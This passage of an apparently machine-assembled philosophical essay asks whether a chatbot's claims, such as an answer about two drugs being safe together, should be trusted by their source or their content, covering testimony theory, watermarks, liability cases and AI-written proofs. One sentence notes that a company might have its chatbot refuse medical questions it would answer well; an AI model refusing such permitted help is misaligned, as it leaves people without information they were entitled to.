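# Should AI-generated claims be trusted by provenance or by content evaluation?

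## What it means to trust a claim by its source or by its content

Most of what anyone knows about history, medicine or last night's news comes from other people's statements. Philosophers call such statements testimony, even outside a court. They have long disagreed about when a hearer may believe testimony, but nobody in the debate doubts that people need it. Gelfert (2018), in *Testimony*, illustrates this agreement with the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume's remark that "there is no species of reasoning more common, more useful" than reasoning from what others report.

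Chatbots now produce statements that look just like testimony. Chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn to produce text from huge collections of it. A reader can decide whether to trust a chatbot's answer by provenance, meaning where the claim comes from, or by content evaluation, meaning a judgment of the claim itself.

Suppose a patient who already takes one drug is prescribed another, and she asks a chatbot whether it is safe to take them together. The chatbot answers yes, explaining that the body clears the two drugs by different routes, so neither should build up because of the other. She can judge this answer by its source, asking which system wrote it, whether anybody takes responsibility for it, and how often such answers have been right. Or she can judge it by its content, checking whether the explanation supports it and comparing it with what she knows about her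 medicines and the information in a pharmacist's reference book. The two methods can lead to different conclusions, because a system with an excellent record may be wrong about this pair of drugs and an unreliable source may be right by luck.

### What provenance can mean

Someone who asks where a claim came from may want to know what produced it, who vouches for it, or how reliable its source has been. These questions seldom need separating when the source is a human expert. A hospital pharmacist who answers a patient's question, for example, produced the answer, is professionally responsible for it, and has a record of getting such questions right or wrong.

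With a chatbot, what produced a claim, who vouches for it, and how accurate the source has been are separate questions. If a pharmacist pastes a chatbot's paragraph into a signed letter, a machine produced the words but a person vouches for them. If a researcher has asked the chatbot a thousand drug-interaction questions and found 980 of the answers correct, the chatbot has a good record on such questions, but nobody vouches for the particular answer on a patient's screen.

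A watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that a developer places in AI output so that a detector can recognise it, is evidence only of what produced the text. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google, notes that tools such as SynthID, the company's own watermarking tool, mainly indicate whether content is AI-generated, which is no sign that it is untrustworthy. A person may use AI to remove the background from an honest photograph, while somebody else misleads the public with a real photograph taken out of context. The patient would learn nothing from a watermark, since she already knows she is typing to a chatbot. If she had found the same paragraph on an online forum, a detector could tell her that a machine wrote it, but she would still not know whether anyone had checked it or how good that machine is on drug interactions.

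Marchal and colleagues want provenance tools to grow into a system for verifying who created a piece of content, why, and on whose authority. They discuss signed credentials that would name an AI agent's developer and model version. These would help a reader identify who vouches for a claim. They would not include an error rate, but a reader could look one up if somebody had tested that version.

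Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, argues that a single percentage of true outputs would mean little for a chatbot, because a figure for one product does not carry over to another, developers alter a product between conversations, and accuracy varies with the topic and even the wording of the prompt. All of this seems right, but it is a reason to want narrower records rather than to give up on them. The patient would learn much more from a thousand checked answers about drug interactions, from the version she is using, than from the system's general reputation for being clever. This would be true even if the same system were hopeless at citing case law.

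### What content evaluation can mean

The easiest way to evaluate a claim is to compare it with what one already believes. Magnus calls this a sniff test and thinks that with chatbots it can justify rejecting an answer but not accepting one, because a chatbot does not distinguish between asserting something and guessing at it. In his example, ChatGPT credited the "James-Rudner-Douglas thesis", an idea in the philosophy of science, to William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. The name of the thesis is enough to show that two of the three are wrong. The sniff test would barely help the patient, because "safe together" and "not safe together" would sound equally plausible to her.

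Assessing the argument is harder for the reader. The philosopher of language Paul Grice noticed that a speaker who lays out a proof does not expect the hearer to accept the conclusion on her authority. In a passage that *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) discusses, he wrote, "The premises, not trust in U, are supposed to do the work", where U is the speaker. A reader who knows some pharmacology would see that the chatbot's conclusion does not follow even if its premise is true, because two drugs that leave each other's levels in the blood unchanged can still do harm together, for instance if both lower blood pressure. The patient has no way of telling whether the premise is true. She would have to take it on trust from the same chatbot, so for her the argument has mostly moved that trust from the conclusion to the premise.

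She can also check the claim independently by looking the pair up in an interaction database or phoning a pharmacist. This is her best option, but it is only partly an evaluation of content, since she believes the database because of who compiled it. Some checks don't depend on trusting a source. A mathematician can work through a proof, and a programmer can run code to see whether it does what it should. In medicine, almost every check open to a layperson relies on somebody else's word, so she still has to judge provenance, but of a different source.

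### Vigilance towards the source and towards the content

People also seem to check both source and content without being told to. Sperber and colleagues, a group of cognitive scientists and philosophers, propose that humans have mental mechanisms for "epistemic vigilance", which guard against misinformation from others. Their argument is evolutionary. A listener wants information that is true and relevant, but a speaker wants to produce some effect in the listener, and a falsehood will sometimes do that better. If listeners had no defence, listening would stop being worthwhile. Since people do go on listening to each other, they must be adjusting their trust at least tolerably well. Sperber and colleagues compare this to a crowded pavement, where pedestrians walk without fear of collision because everyone is paying some attention to everyone else.

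Vigilance towards the source means checking for competence and benevolence, that is, whether the informant has real information and intends to share it. Both vary with the subject and the occasion. In an example from "Epistemic Vigilance", one might trust Joan on Japanese prints, but less so when she has one to sell. Vigilance towards the content mainly means checking for coherence. To understand an utterance, a listener has to recall some related beliefs, and can then use them to notice a contradiction with little extra effort. In extreme cases, the content alone is enough to decide whether a claim is true. A logical proof is believable even from a liar, and "I am mute" is false whenever someone says it aloud.

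When a statement clashes with what the listener believes, the two kinds of vigilance have to work together. Suppose the patient half remembers a warning on the leaflet that came with her first drug. She will discard the chatbot's answer if she thinks chatbots are unreliable, but she will discard the memory if she thinks highly of them and the memory is faint. If she is confident of both, Sperber and colleagues point out, she must revise either her belief about the drug or her belief that the source is reliable, and it is not obvious which.

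Mercier (2021), in *How Good Are We At Evaluating Communicated Information?*, is optimistic about how well people in general evaluate what they are told. He argues that they reject messages that clash with their prior beliefs, unless the source has earned their trust or gives good arguments. But this filter only catches claims that conflict with what someone already believes, so it doesn't help a patient with no opinion about these two drugs judge a chatbot's answer.

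Vigilance towards the source is also fallible, because it depends partly on cues such as writing style. A person who writes like a physicist has usually learned some physics, so readers reasonably treat the style as evidence. Magnus argues that language models break this correlation because their training makes them write like experts whether or not the text is correct. Benevolence is also hard to establish. Whatever one thinks about a chatbot's motives, the company that trains it has commercial interests that only partly overlap with the patient's interests.

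### Reductionism and anti-reductionism

Philosophers of testimony divide into two main camps on when people are entitled to trust a claim, which is a separate question from when they actually do.

Reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to believe a speaker. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, these reasons must support the reliability of the testimony and must not ultimately rest on more testimony. The hearer must also have no "undefeated defeater", meaning an unrebutted reason to think the statement false or unlikely. The view is called reductionism because it reduces learning from others to perception, memory and inference. I hear you say something, remember that people like you have usually been right, and conclude that you are probably right now. Philosophers usually trace the view to Hume.

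The main argument for reductionism is that any weaker standard permits gullibility. If readers didn't need positive reasons to believe a claim, they could justifiably believe an anonymous blogger only because nothing counted against the post.

Reductionists disagree about what a hearer's reasons for trust should cover. Global reductionists want evidence that testimony in general is reliable. Critics reply that no one could collect it. I may need Bill's word to check Alice's, and Carly's to check Bill's, and no one has the time to confirm a fair sample of what they have heard about history, medicine and biology. The Oxford philosopher Elizabeth Fricker objected that "testimony in general" is not a useful category, since people are very reliable about their own taste in music and much less so about politics. She defends a local version, on which the hearer needs reasons to trust this speaker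 on this occasion. This requirement is easier to meet, but may still be too strict. Three-year-olds have had no chance to check their parents' reliability, and travellers know almost nothing about the stranger who directs them to their hotel, yet both seem to learn something. Fricker exempts young children from the requirement and keeps it for adults.

Anti-reductionists turn the burden round. A hearer may believe what a speaker says by default, unless there is reason for doubt. The chief attraction is that people then know roughly as much as they think they know. Beyond that, each defender has an explanation of why the default is reasonable:

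- Thomas Reid, Hume's contemporary and critic, thought that God had given humans a disposition to speak the truth and a matching disposition to believe what they hear.
- The Australian philosopher C. A. J. Coady drew on the existence of shared language. Words could not have acquired stable public meanings unless most people used them truthfully most of the time.
- Tyler Burge, an American philosopher, argued for what he called the Acceptance Principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* lays out the argument in three steps: words are a sign of thought, thought is a sign of a rational source, and one can rely on rational sources to present the truth. Burge at first believed that this could give a hearer a warrant owing nothing to experience. He later called that a large mistake, because the hearer has to perceive the words, but he kept the principle.

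The standard objection is again gullibility, which the philosopher Jennifer Lackey illustrates with an example. Someone sees aliens drop a notebook, written in what looks like English, which reports that hungry tigers have eaten some of the aliens' friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt the report, but believing it still seems irrational.

Some psychologists have thought that experiments support the default. Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues showed people sentences about invented word meanings ("A Monishna is a star"), each followed by a signal marking it true or false, and distracted some of them during the signal. Those people later tended to remember false sentences as true, as if they had believed each sentence first and needed extra effort to reject it. Sperber and colleagues reasonably doubt this interpretation, since it made no difference to the participants whether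 a Monishna is a star. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov ran similar experiments with sentences whose falsity would matter, such as "Patrick is a good father", the automatic acceptance disappeared. The patient's question about her drugs is much more like these sentences, because a false answer would matter to her.

Both camps are theories about trusting a speaker, so both are primarily about provenance, and they don't correspond one-to-one to the two questions the patient can ask. Both also allow a claim's content to override trust in the speaker, because obvious absurdity is a reason for doubt.

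### What follows for a chatbot

An anti-reductionist has to decide whether default trust in testimony extends to a machine, and the usual grounds for that trust do not transfer well. Reid's dispositions belong to human nature. Coady's argument concerns the speakers whose truthfulness keeps a language going, and a chatbot learned from the record those speakers left but is not one of them. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) says that a language model inherits "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing". According to the paper, this inheritance supports an output only where people's corrections to their claims survive the selection of training text and the training itself. It predicts that broad features of a practice will survive more consistently than sources, exact wording or the reasons for doubting a particular claim. If so, the patient should expect the chatbot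 to be better on general pharmacology than on the one exception that applies to her two drugs.

If a language model's words are not a sign of thought, the first step of Burge's argument is in doubt. Fricker takes a view of this kind. In a 2023 talk to the University of Oxford's *Metaphysics and Epistemology Group*, she argued that the output of systems like Siri and ChatGPT is "fake testimony", which imitates an intentional act of communication without being one. She treated how far this changes what people can learn from such output as a further question.

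One could try to repair the argument by dropping the requirement that the source can think. Marchal and colleagues' position would allow this, since they hold that an AI system needs no intentions or understanding of truth so long as it reliably tracks the truth. But then somebody has to show that the system is reliable, so trust is no longer the default and needs positive reasons. The patient is in some ways like the person who finds the aliens' notebook in Lackey's example, because she is reading fluent English whose connection to the facts is unclear. Her advantage is that people have checked a great many chatbot answers but none of the aliens' writing.

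So on either theory, much depends on what positive reasons she could have. Magnus considers the methods people use on unfamiliar websites, which are style, plausibility, authority, calibration and sampling, and finds each inadequate for chatbots.

His case against authority is that a chatbot has a map of what people say but no independent contact with what they are talking about. He cites the American lawyers whom a judge fined in 2023 for submitting invented cases. ChatGPT had told one of them it had found the cases in legal databases, which it could not consult. This part of the argument is dated, because he tested ChatGPT 3.5, and Marchal and colleagues describe newer research agents that search, compare several sources and go back when the sources conflict.

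The worry about calibration has held up better. People calibrate a source by testing it on topics they know, then trusting it on topics they don't. Magnus found that ChatGPT could be good on a well-known topic and flatly wrong on a related but obscure one. A human expert's knowledge is unlikely to run out exactly where the questioner's does, but a language model's may, because little-discussed topics appear less in the training text and are also the ones a layperson hasn't heard about. If the patient tests the chatbot on a well-known interaction, she learns little about its reliability on a rare one.

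Sampling, or asking several sources, helps only if their errors are independent. Marchal and colleagues warn that systems with overlapping training data and similar objectives may converge, so asking a second chatbot may add less than it appears to.

A published test of this model on this kind of question would give the patient a much better reason to trust the claim. She would know of the test only through testimony, so the track record would be only as reliable as the people who reported it. A strict reductionist might object to her relying on it for that reason, but this objection is too strong, because it would also rule out relying on a pharmacist's licence.

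Marchal and colleagues would add two properties to competence. One is falsifiability, by which they mean that the system sets out its evidence and reasoning so that others can show it to be wrong. The other is a pattern of "epistemically virtuous" behaviour, such as admitting the limits of its knowledge. They also report that current models still tend to be overconfident, so the patient cannot yet infer much from a confident tone.

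*A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) suggests another kind of reason to trust a claim, which is evidence that the model understands the subject. A doctor deciding how far to rely on a model needs to know whether it understands how a disease's causes, symptoms and treatments are related or is only repeating medical language. Such evidence would be especially valuable for a rare combination of drugs on which nobody has tested the model. It would have to come from research into the model's inner workings, which patients can't do themselves.

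### Four positions

The disagreement is then about which of these reasons should govern trust, and there are four main answers.

- One group of philosophers thinks that a machine's output gives the patient a reason to believe only if some person takes responsibility for it, a condition that Sparrow (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, derives from the idea that asserting something is an action for which the speaker must be answerable.
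- Others think that the origin of the answer is beside the point, and that she should believe it exactly as far as its plausibility, its argument and any independent check support it.
- Defenders of deference think that if the chatbot has a better record than she has on questions like this one, she should let its verdict replace her own judgment.
- Those who would weigh source and content together think that she should count the chatbot's answer as one piece of evidence, give it the weight that its reliability on such questions warrants, and set it beside everything else she knows.

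## The view that a claim needs someone who answers for it

Suppose the patient receives the same paragraph about her two drugs from the chatbot and in a letter from the hospital pharmacist. The explanation is equally convincing in both, and checking it against a reference book would give the same result. Most people would still trust the letter more. One school of philosophers thinks they are right to, because the pharmacist has vouched for what she wrote.

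Some of the difference is about accuracy. Brett Reynolds, in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, considers the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". If a laboratory reports this from a calibrated instrument, its logs, its reference standards and later uses of the result can all expose a mistake. If a language model writes it because such numbers are typical of such reports, none of those checks has influenced it. The sentence means the same either way, but a reader has far better grounds for believing the laboratory. Someone who ignores origin therefore throws away useful evidence, even if she reads the whole text.

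Philosophers who want someone to answer for a claim think the patient would still be missing something even if the chatbot were just as accurate as the pharmacist.

### A speaker's word as a reason to believe

This view rests on a theory of testimony called the assurance view. It holds that telling people something gives them a reason to believe it because the speaker takes responsibility for its truth. The American philosopher Richard Moran defends it in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, where he distinguishes believing a speaker from believing a statement.

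The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats an example of Kant's that shows the distinction. If I pack a suitcase in front of you, you may conclude that I am leaving town. I have given you evidence, perhaps on purpose and perhaps to mislead you, but I have not told you anything. If I say "I am leaving town", I invite you to believe me, and I become responsible for whether it is true. Edward Hinchman, another defender of the view, also describes telling as an invitation to trust.

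Following the philosopher Angus Ross, Moran holds that a speaker who answers for a claim gives the hearer a different kind of reason from ordinary evidence. A suitcase is evidence whatever I think about it, but my words count as a reason because I freely offer them as one. In a passage that Sanford Goldberg quotes, Moran describes the value of such words as "publicly conferred" on them by the speaker.

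Liars also give assurances. Moran answers that an assurance always gives the hearer a reason to believe, but that how good the reason is depends on background conditions, such as whether the speaker is sincere and has taken care to find out. Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios producidos por IA*, think the assurance view still needs an explanation of why an assurance should have anything to do with the truth. They find one in the work of Paul Faulkner, a philosopher who emphasises that hearers depend on speakers and that speakers know it. A speaker caught lying loses her reputation, and with it many other things that depend on people trusting her. Social norms therefore make it likely that what speakers tell people is true.

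This is a sensible repair, but it changes the argument, which now gives two separate reasons to want someone who answers for a claim. The first is that answerable people take more care, so their claims are more often true. Answerability is then evidence of truth, and other evidence, such as a long record of correct answers, could in principle replace it. The second is that a hearer who has someone's word can hold that person to it, and no error rate, however low, can replace that. How much the patient loses by asking a chatbot depends on which reason matters to her.

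### The testimony gap

Sparrow and his co-author Gene Flenady, both at Monash University in Australia, develop a similar thought into an argument about machines. It goes like this:

1. Asserting something is an action, and whoever does it takes on a responsibility to justify the claim.
2. Machines cannot be responsible for what they do.
3. So machines cannot assert anything, and their outputs are not testimony.
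4. So a machine's output gives people a reason to believe something only where one or more people accept responsibility for it.

The account of assertion comes from the American philosopher Robert Brandom. He thinks that people understand a claim by knowing what it commits them to. Someone who says that an object is made wholly of copper ought to accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it is made of aluminium. The commitments include actions. In one of Brandom's examples, a two-year-old confidently announces that the house is on fire but is not about to grab a favourite toy and run, so the child does not really mean it. Adults who fail to live up to their claims face criticism, embarrassment or, for professional malpractice, formal punishment.

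There is a near-consensus in AI ethics that machines cannot be responsible, though ethicists disagree about why. Sparrow and Flenady argue that holding someone responsible only makes sense if we can imagine that person feeling remorse or suffering punishment. We recognise remorse, and distinguish it from irritation, by faces and tones of voice, so we would not know what to look for in something that looks like a filing cabinet. They admit that this reason is contentious, but their argument works for anyone who accepts its second premise, that machines cannot be responsible, on other grounds.

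An obvious objection is that a machine can be reliable without being responsible. Sparrow and Flenady respond with another of Brandom's examples, a parrot that has learned to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. A listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, just as she could from a photocell. But the parrot has not described anything, and it has no idea that red things are coloured or that they are not green. They think AI outputs are like the squawks. A person who has watched a machine for a long time may form beliefs from its outputs, but she alone is responsible for those beliefs.

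This concession seems to weaken the view considerably. If the chatbot's answers about drug interactions correlate closely with the truth, the patient can infer that her drugs are probably safe together. She then has a reason to believe it and can reason from it as she would from any other belief. She lacks only somebody to complain to if it is false.

Sparrow and Flenady could reply that hardly anyone has personally watched a machine for long enough to know how reliable it is, so the patient would really be trusting the people who tested it. They think the testimony gap has gone unnoticed because, in nearly every case where we seem to rely on a machine, some human being has already vouched for it. This is right, but the testers vouch only for a test result, for example that 98% of such answers were correct. None of them has said anything about the patient's two drugs. The argument therefore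 supports the conclusion that someone must answer for the machine's reliability, which is weaker than saying that someone must answer for each claim.

The comparison with parrots is also dated. Sparrow and Flenady anticipated chatbots that could trace the connections between concepts, but argued that these would still fall short in action. ChatGPT might report that red things are coloured, but it could not stop at a red light or take responsibility for failing to. Driverless cars do stop at red lights, so we can no longer safely say that machines fail to grasp "red" when they have to act, and the argument now rests on responsibility alone.

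### Why the same words can have a different value

In *LLM-generated text is not testimony* (2025), TsviBT, an essayist on the online forum LessWrong, reaches a similar conclusion with less reliance on philosophical theory. TsviBT argues that how a reader should interpret a text, and what she can usefully do next, depend on the process that produced it. The essay rejects the idea that text "screens off" thought, meaning that once you have the text, knowing what thinking produced it adds nothing.

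According to TsviBT, someone who asserts a claim also implies that she uses words roughly as the hearer does, that she came to believe the claim in a way that generally leads to true beliefs, and that she will keep thinking about it if the hearer wants to pursue it. The hearer can ask her for an example, or which alternatives she rejected. She also stakes some of her reputation. People informally keep track of who is worth listening to on different subjects, such as mathematics or emotional problems, and they update this record when someone turns out to be wrong.

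A claim with a known speaker is also easier to trace. In TsviBT's example, David thinks a group should ostracise Alice, because Carol says she is a liar and Bob says she is a cheat. If Carol and Bob both got this from Eve, David has one witness instead of two. Nobody can check for a shared origin when claims arrive without a source, and TsviBT worries that such claims are mistaken for a consensus. If the patient found her chatbot's answer on five websites, she likewise couldn't tell whether the sites had reached it independently.

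One of the essay's readers suggested a good test of the general thesis, which compares two posts. One is a 2,000-digit number that refutes the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about whole numbers, and anyone with a computer can verify the refutation. The other is a collection of first-person stories about human rights abuses, from interviews with Vietnam veterans in nursing homes. If an AI turned out to have written both, the number would be as valuable as before, but the stories would be worthless. So readers can sometimes judge a text without knowing what thought went into it, to the extent that they can check it without the author. The patient's paragraph is an intermediate case, because it doesn't depend on anyone's personal experience but she can't verify it by reading it.

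### Which of TsviBT's premises still hold

TsviBT was careful to say "as of 2025". Some of the essay's claims about what language models can do are now out of date.

One argument for this view is that no mind behind the text "is carrying out investigations", so nothing behind the text will run experiments, find new information or correct itself. Commenters disputed this, pointing out that GPT-5 already wrote code, noticed its own mistakes and looked things up. TsviBT replied that the relevant investigations are those that lead to interesting new concepts.

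AI has since met this narrower standard too. In October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimisation problems are hard to solve even approximately. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) published text messages about it from his wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for many years. She thought the paper was horribly written, but said the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test". This code seems clearly to count as an interesting new concept.

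TsviBT also claims that a reader cannot question the thought behind AI text. Moshkovitz came close to doing so when she asked OpenAI's model Astra exactly what one component of the proof guaranteed. She got an answer, which Astra assembled from statements throughout the paper. Many human authors don't manage this, but any sufficiently patient reader could have given the same answer. TsviBT also wants to know what the author tried and abandoned, and a model that reconstructs an argument from the finished text can't supply that.

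Whether a model corrects itself depends on how people set it up. Reynolds contrasts a model that answers only from its training with one that can write a program, run it, read the error message and revise the program. People's past corrections may have shaped the training of both, but only the second can detect a new mistake and change its output in response. Even then, the check has to be reasonably independent of whatever caused the mistake. TsviBT's complaint largely fails if the patient's chatbot consults a current database of drug interactions before answering, but it stands if the chatbot answers only from its training.

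The premise about reputation has held up best. Even the commenter who defended GPT-5's investigations conceded that the model learned nothing from the exchange, because nobody adjusted it afterwards. If the chatbot is wrong about the patient's drugs, it loses nothing. But listeners can also use a reputation to judge how reliable a speaker has been, and researchers can find this out for a model by testing it. Only reputation's other function, giving the speaker a motive to be careful, requires a speaker with something to lose. Here, only the company behind the model can have that motive.

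TsviBT's fallback argument is that even if language models turn out to be minds, the text they write for you "is not your testimony". No improvement in AI could undermine this argument. It is persuasive as a rule for people who publish AI text under their own names, though, as another commenter noticed, it would apply almost equally to a human ghostwriter. It has little bearing on the patient, who knows that she is talking to a chatbot.

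### Ways of learning that need no one's word

Jennifer Lackey, whose example of the aliens' notebook counted against default trust, is also a leading critic of the idea that testimony passes a speaker's belief on to a hearer. In her book *Learning from Words* (2008), she argues that we learn from what speakers say, not from what they believe. Her best-known example is a schoolteacher who believes in creationism for religious reasons but teaches evolution because she recognises that the evidence supports it. Her pupils learn about evolution from her even though she does not believe in it.

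Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, recounts another of Lackey's examples, Sylvia Plath's diaries, which were published after the poet's death. Plath did not directly intend anyone to read them, so she gave readers no assurance, yet people learn about her life from them. Lackey concludes that an act of communication is testimony if the speaker reasonably intends it to convey some information or a hearer reasonably takes it to convey that information.

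Moran could reply that a reader of the diaries, like someone watching me pack my suitcase, has excellent evidence but has not been told anything. This may well be right. If so, a person can learn a great deal from words without an assurance, which is all the patient needs if she only wants to know whether her drugs are safe. Lackey would not extend her view to chatbots, because she reserves testimony for persons, who have intentions, desires and goals. But it is not obvious why a hearer could not reasonably take a chatbot's sentence to convey information.

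One can also treat a chatbot's answer as a reading from an instrument rather than as testimony. A fuel gauge, for example, can be informative without anyone giving their word. Goldberg defines an instrument-based belief as one "formed through reliance on an instrument's output or 'read-out'". He says that if a computer gives false information, we blame the programmer or the way we used the program, not the computer. According to the philosopher Ernest Sosa, the justification for trusting an instrument builds up by induction, as it keeps turning out to be right.

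Freiman (2023), in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI*, objects that theories of instruments were made for needles and warning lights. They examine whether the gauge works and whether the user has read it correctly, but barely address the content of a sentence. In practice, a chatbot is also harder to calibrate than a fuel gauge. A driver who has checked the gauge a few times knows roughly how far to trust it, because it measures only one quantity. A chatbot's accuracy varies so much by topic that a user would have to treat it as thousands of gauges, most of which nobody has calibrated. This is a reason for more testing, but it does not show that the patient needs someone to vouch for the claim.

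Freiman's own proposal is a new category, "AI-testimony", with three conditions:

- The output states a proposition, or the hearer can infer one from it.
- An AI generated the proposition, and an algorithm delivered it without direct human involvement. A defibrillator that tells bystanders where to attach its pads fails this condition, because a person wrote the message in advance. So does a phone that reads out a text message from one's brother.
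- Receiving the output is similar, as an experience, to receiving testimony from a human. This is a matter of degree, so a talking humanoid robot meets the condition more fully than a chat window does.

One of his examples is Helen, a virtual assistant that used World Health Organization data to tell people how many COVID-19 vaccine doses had been given worldwide. No human had thought of the particular sentence Helen sent or decided to send it.

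The category of AI-testimony is a useful description of what chatbots do, but it doesn't help much with deciding when to believe them. On Freiman's definition, a person gains knowledge by AI-testimony if the three conditions hold and the proposition is true. He does not require the AI to be reliable, so under the definition as written, the patient would gain knowledge even from an unreliable chatbot's correct guess. The condition about human likeness makes this worse, because an AI can sound human without being accurate, and Freiman cites the argument that emotive language from chatbots is manipulative. He thinks responsibility belongs to the people and institutions behind the technology, and leaves open how they should divide it.

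Petruzella (2025), in *The Inconsistency Critique*, starts from how people already treat chatbots. Users tell them that they are wrong, accept their corrections, hold them to standards of consistency and get annoyed when they are evasive, which nobody does with a thermometer. In terms borrowed from Miranda Fricker (not Elizabeth Fricker), people treat chatbots as informants and not as mere sources of information. Petruzella's main interest is in AI systems' reports about their own inner states, which people dismiss even while they rely on the same systems for facts. Petruzella argues that anyone who treats AI output as testimony on most subjects needs a principled reason for refusing to do so on this one.

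Petruzella admits that the evidence for these habits is mostly introspection and the design of the products, and does not amount to formal social science. The design is also a problem for the argument, because companies build chatbots that apologise and say "I was mistaken", so people's willingness to treat them as informants may only show that the design works. The patient can take an apology from the pharmacist as a sign that the pharmacist has reconsidered, but she can take the chatbot's apology that way only if it would have kept to its answer when it was right.

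### When a person vouches for what an AI produced

Sparrow and Flenady do not want people to stop using AI. They think a person can turn a machine's output into a real claim by vouching for it, and that the community decides who is in a position to do so. That person normally needs some way to assess whether the machine works, but she need not be able to explain how it works. It may be enough that she has found it reliable over time and that her peers respect her judgment. If someone challenges her, she cannot answer that the machine said so, because that would be an excuse for her mistake and would not justify the claim.

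Theoretical computer science now has many examples of this. A minimum spanning tree connects every point in a network using links with the smallest total length or cost, such as the least cable that joins every house in a village. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) gives a method of finding one that makes no random choices and takes time proportional to the size of the network, which researchers had wanted for decades. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, quotes the paper's statement that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The AI was the model 6.2 Astra, and the three researchers verified, simplified and clarified its ideas.

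Their case easily meets Sparrow and Flenady's conditions, because they are experts and can defend any step a colleague doubts without mentioning Astra. It also avoids a dilemma that TsviBT poses for anyone who shares AI text with something surprising in it. If you haven't investigated the surprising part, you don't know that it is right, and if you have, you could write something better yourself. The three researchers investigated it and then wrote something better themselves.

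They were entitled to vouch for the algorithm because they had evaluated its content: they had followed the argument and found it correct. A specialist who works through the paper can do the same and doesn't need their word, but everyone else relies on it. So at least in mathematics, adoption lets people who can judge a claim's content pass their verdict on to people who can't, and it is as reliable as the evaluation behind it.

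Authors have started to use standard phrases to take responsibility for AI work. *Tight Bounds for $(1+\epsilon)$-Approximation for Minimum Spanning Trees in Doubling Metrics* (2026) reports that ChatGPT helped develop the proofs of two theorems, and that its authors have verified everything and "take full responsibility for the paper". *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026), which concerns the shortest routes from one point in a network to all the others, acknowledges similar help from two OpenAI models and links to files that a computer can use to check results. Reynolds used several language models to draft and edit his paper and accepts responsibility for all its claims and errors. Because the paper is philosophical, no computer can check it, so readers have to judge the arguments or trust him.

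People can sign a claim without checking it. In 2023 a judge fined American lawyers who had put their names to cases that ChatGPT invented. If a hospital pharmacist pastes a chatbot's paragraph into a letter to a patient without reading it, the patient has someone to blame, but the paragraph is no more likely to be true. The patient would want to know whether the pharmacist had checked it. Her signature is only indirect evidence that she had, but it is fairly good evidence because a pharmacist who signs things carelessly may lose her licence.

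The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is a harder case. When OpenAI released it, Aaronson wrote that humans had so far understood hardly any of the 372 proofs. A mathematician could have signed one of these papers straight away, but where a computer had checked the result, her signature would have added nothing to that check.

It can also be unclear whether anyone has adopted a claim. Branum (2026), in *If AI Outputs Aren’t Speech, Who Has to Prove They’re Human?*, defines adopting words as knowingly putting them forward as one's own. Branum gives the example of a campaign volunteer who tells an AI agent to promote a candidate and leaves it running. Weeks later, the agent writes and publishes a post that no human has chosen or seen. The volunteer wanted posts of this kind, but it would be a stretch to say she adopted this one. Branum adds that no existing tool can show whether a person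 adopted a particular text, so readers generally have to take the author's word for it.

### Whether a company can answer for its chatbot

Nobody has adopted the answer on the patient's screen, and requiring a pharmacist to approve each reply would defeat the purpose of the chatbot. The company that runs it is in much the same position as the campaign volunteer, because it started the system without seeing what it would write. Still, the company has money and a reputation to lose, and courts can hold it liable.

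American law is unsettled on who answers for a chatbot's output. Branum discusses *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit over the death of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III after months of conversations with an AI character. The company asked the court to dismiss the case. Judge Anne Conway said she was "not prepared to hold that [LLM] output is speech" and let claims of negligence and product liability proceed. The parties settled in January 2026, so there was no final ruling. It is also undecided whether chatbots fall under Section 230, which stops courts from treating online services as the publishers of other people's content. The legislators who wrote it think chatbots should not.

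Product liability is a strange basis for testimony. A carmaker must answer for a faulty speedometer, but nobody thinks it has told each driver how fast she is going. In other cases the law comes closer to treating a chatbot's words as the company's own. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a British Columbia tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation after its website chatbot misdescribed its bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. But an AI company does not have the authority on the patient's drugs that an airline has on its own fares.

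Liability can do some of what reputation does for a human speaker. A company that pays for harmful errors has a motive to test its chatbot and to have it flag uncertain answers. But the company can also protect itself by loading every answer with warnings, or by having the chatbot refuse medical questions it would have answered well. Still, if the patient wants someone to answer for the claim only because accountable sources are more accurate, liability gives her part of what she wants, and published test results could give her more.

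Liability does less for someone who holds the assurance view. Nobody at the company has considered the patient's two drugs, and by telling users to check important answers, the company has declined to give its word. Making it pay anyway may be good policy, but Sparrow and Flenady warn against confusing this with testimony, since it can mean holding people responsible for claims they never made and could not have stood behind. A company could avoid the problem by vouching for only some answers. It might have pharmacists review the chatbot's answers on the few thousand most common drug combinations, mark those answers as reviewed, and accept liability for mistakes in them. The patient would then have an institution's word for the claim if her combination was one of those reviewed.

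## The view that a claim should be judged on its content alone

A pharmacist reviewing the chatbot's answer for the company would compare it with the evidence about the two drugs. She would reach the same verdict if a colleague or a student had written it. Some people think everyone should judge claims this way, and that the source of the answer the patient received is irrelevant.

The idea is older than AI. In 1690 the English philosopher John Locke wrote that other people's opinions make us "not one jot the more knowing, though they happen to be true". Sperber and colleagues, who quote him, see this as a reaction against medieval scholars, who relied heavily on arguments from authority. By Locke's standard, a patient who takes a pharmacist's word that two drugs are safe together knows no more than one who takes a chatbot's, because neither has seen for herself why they are safe.

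### Why it does not matter who gives an argument

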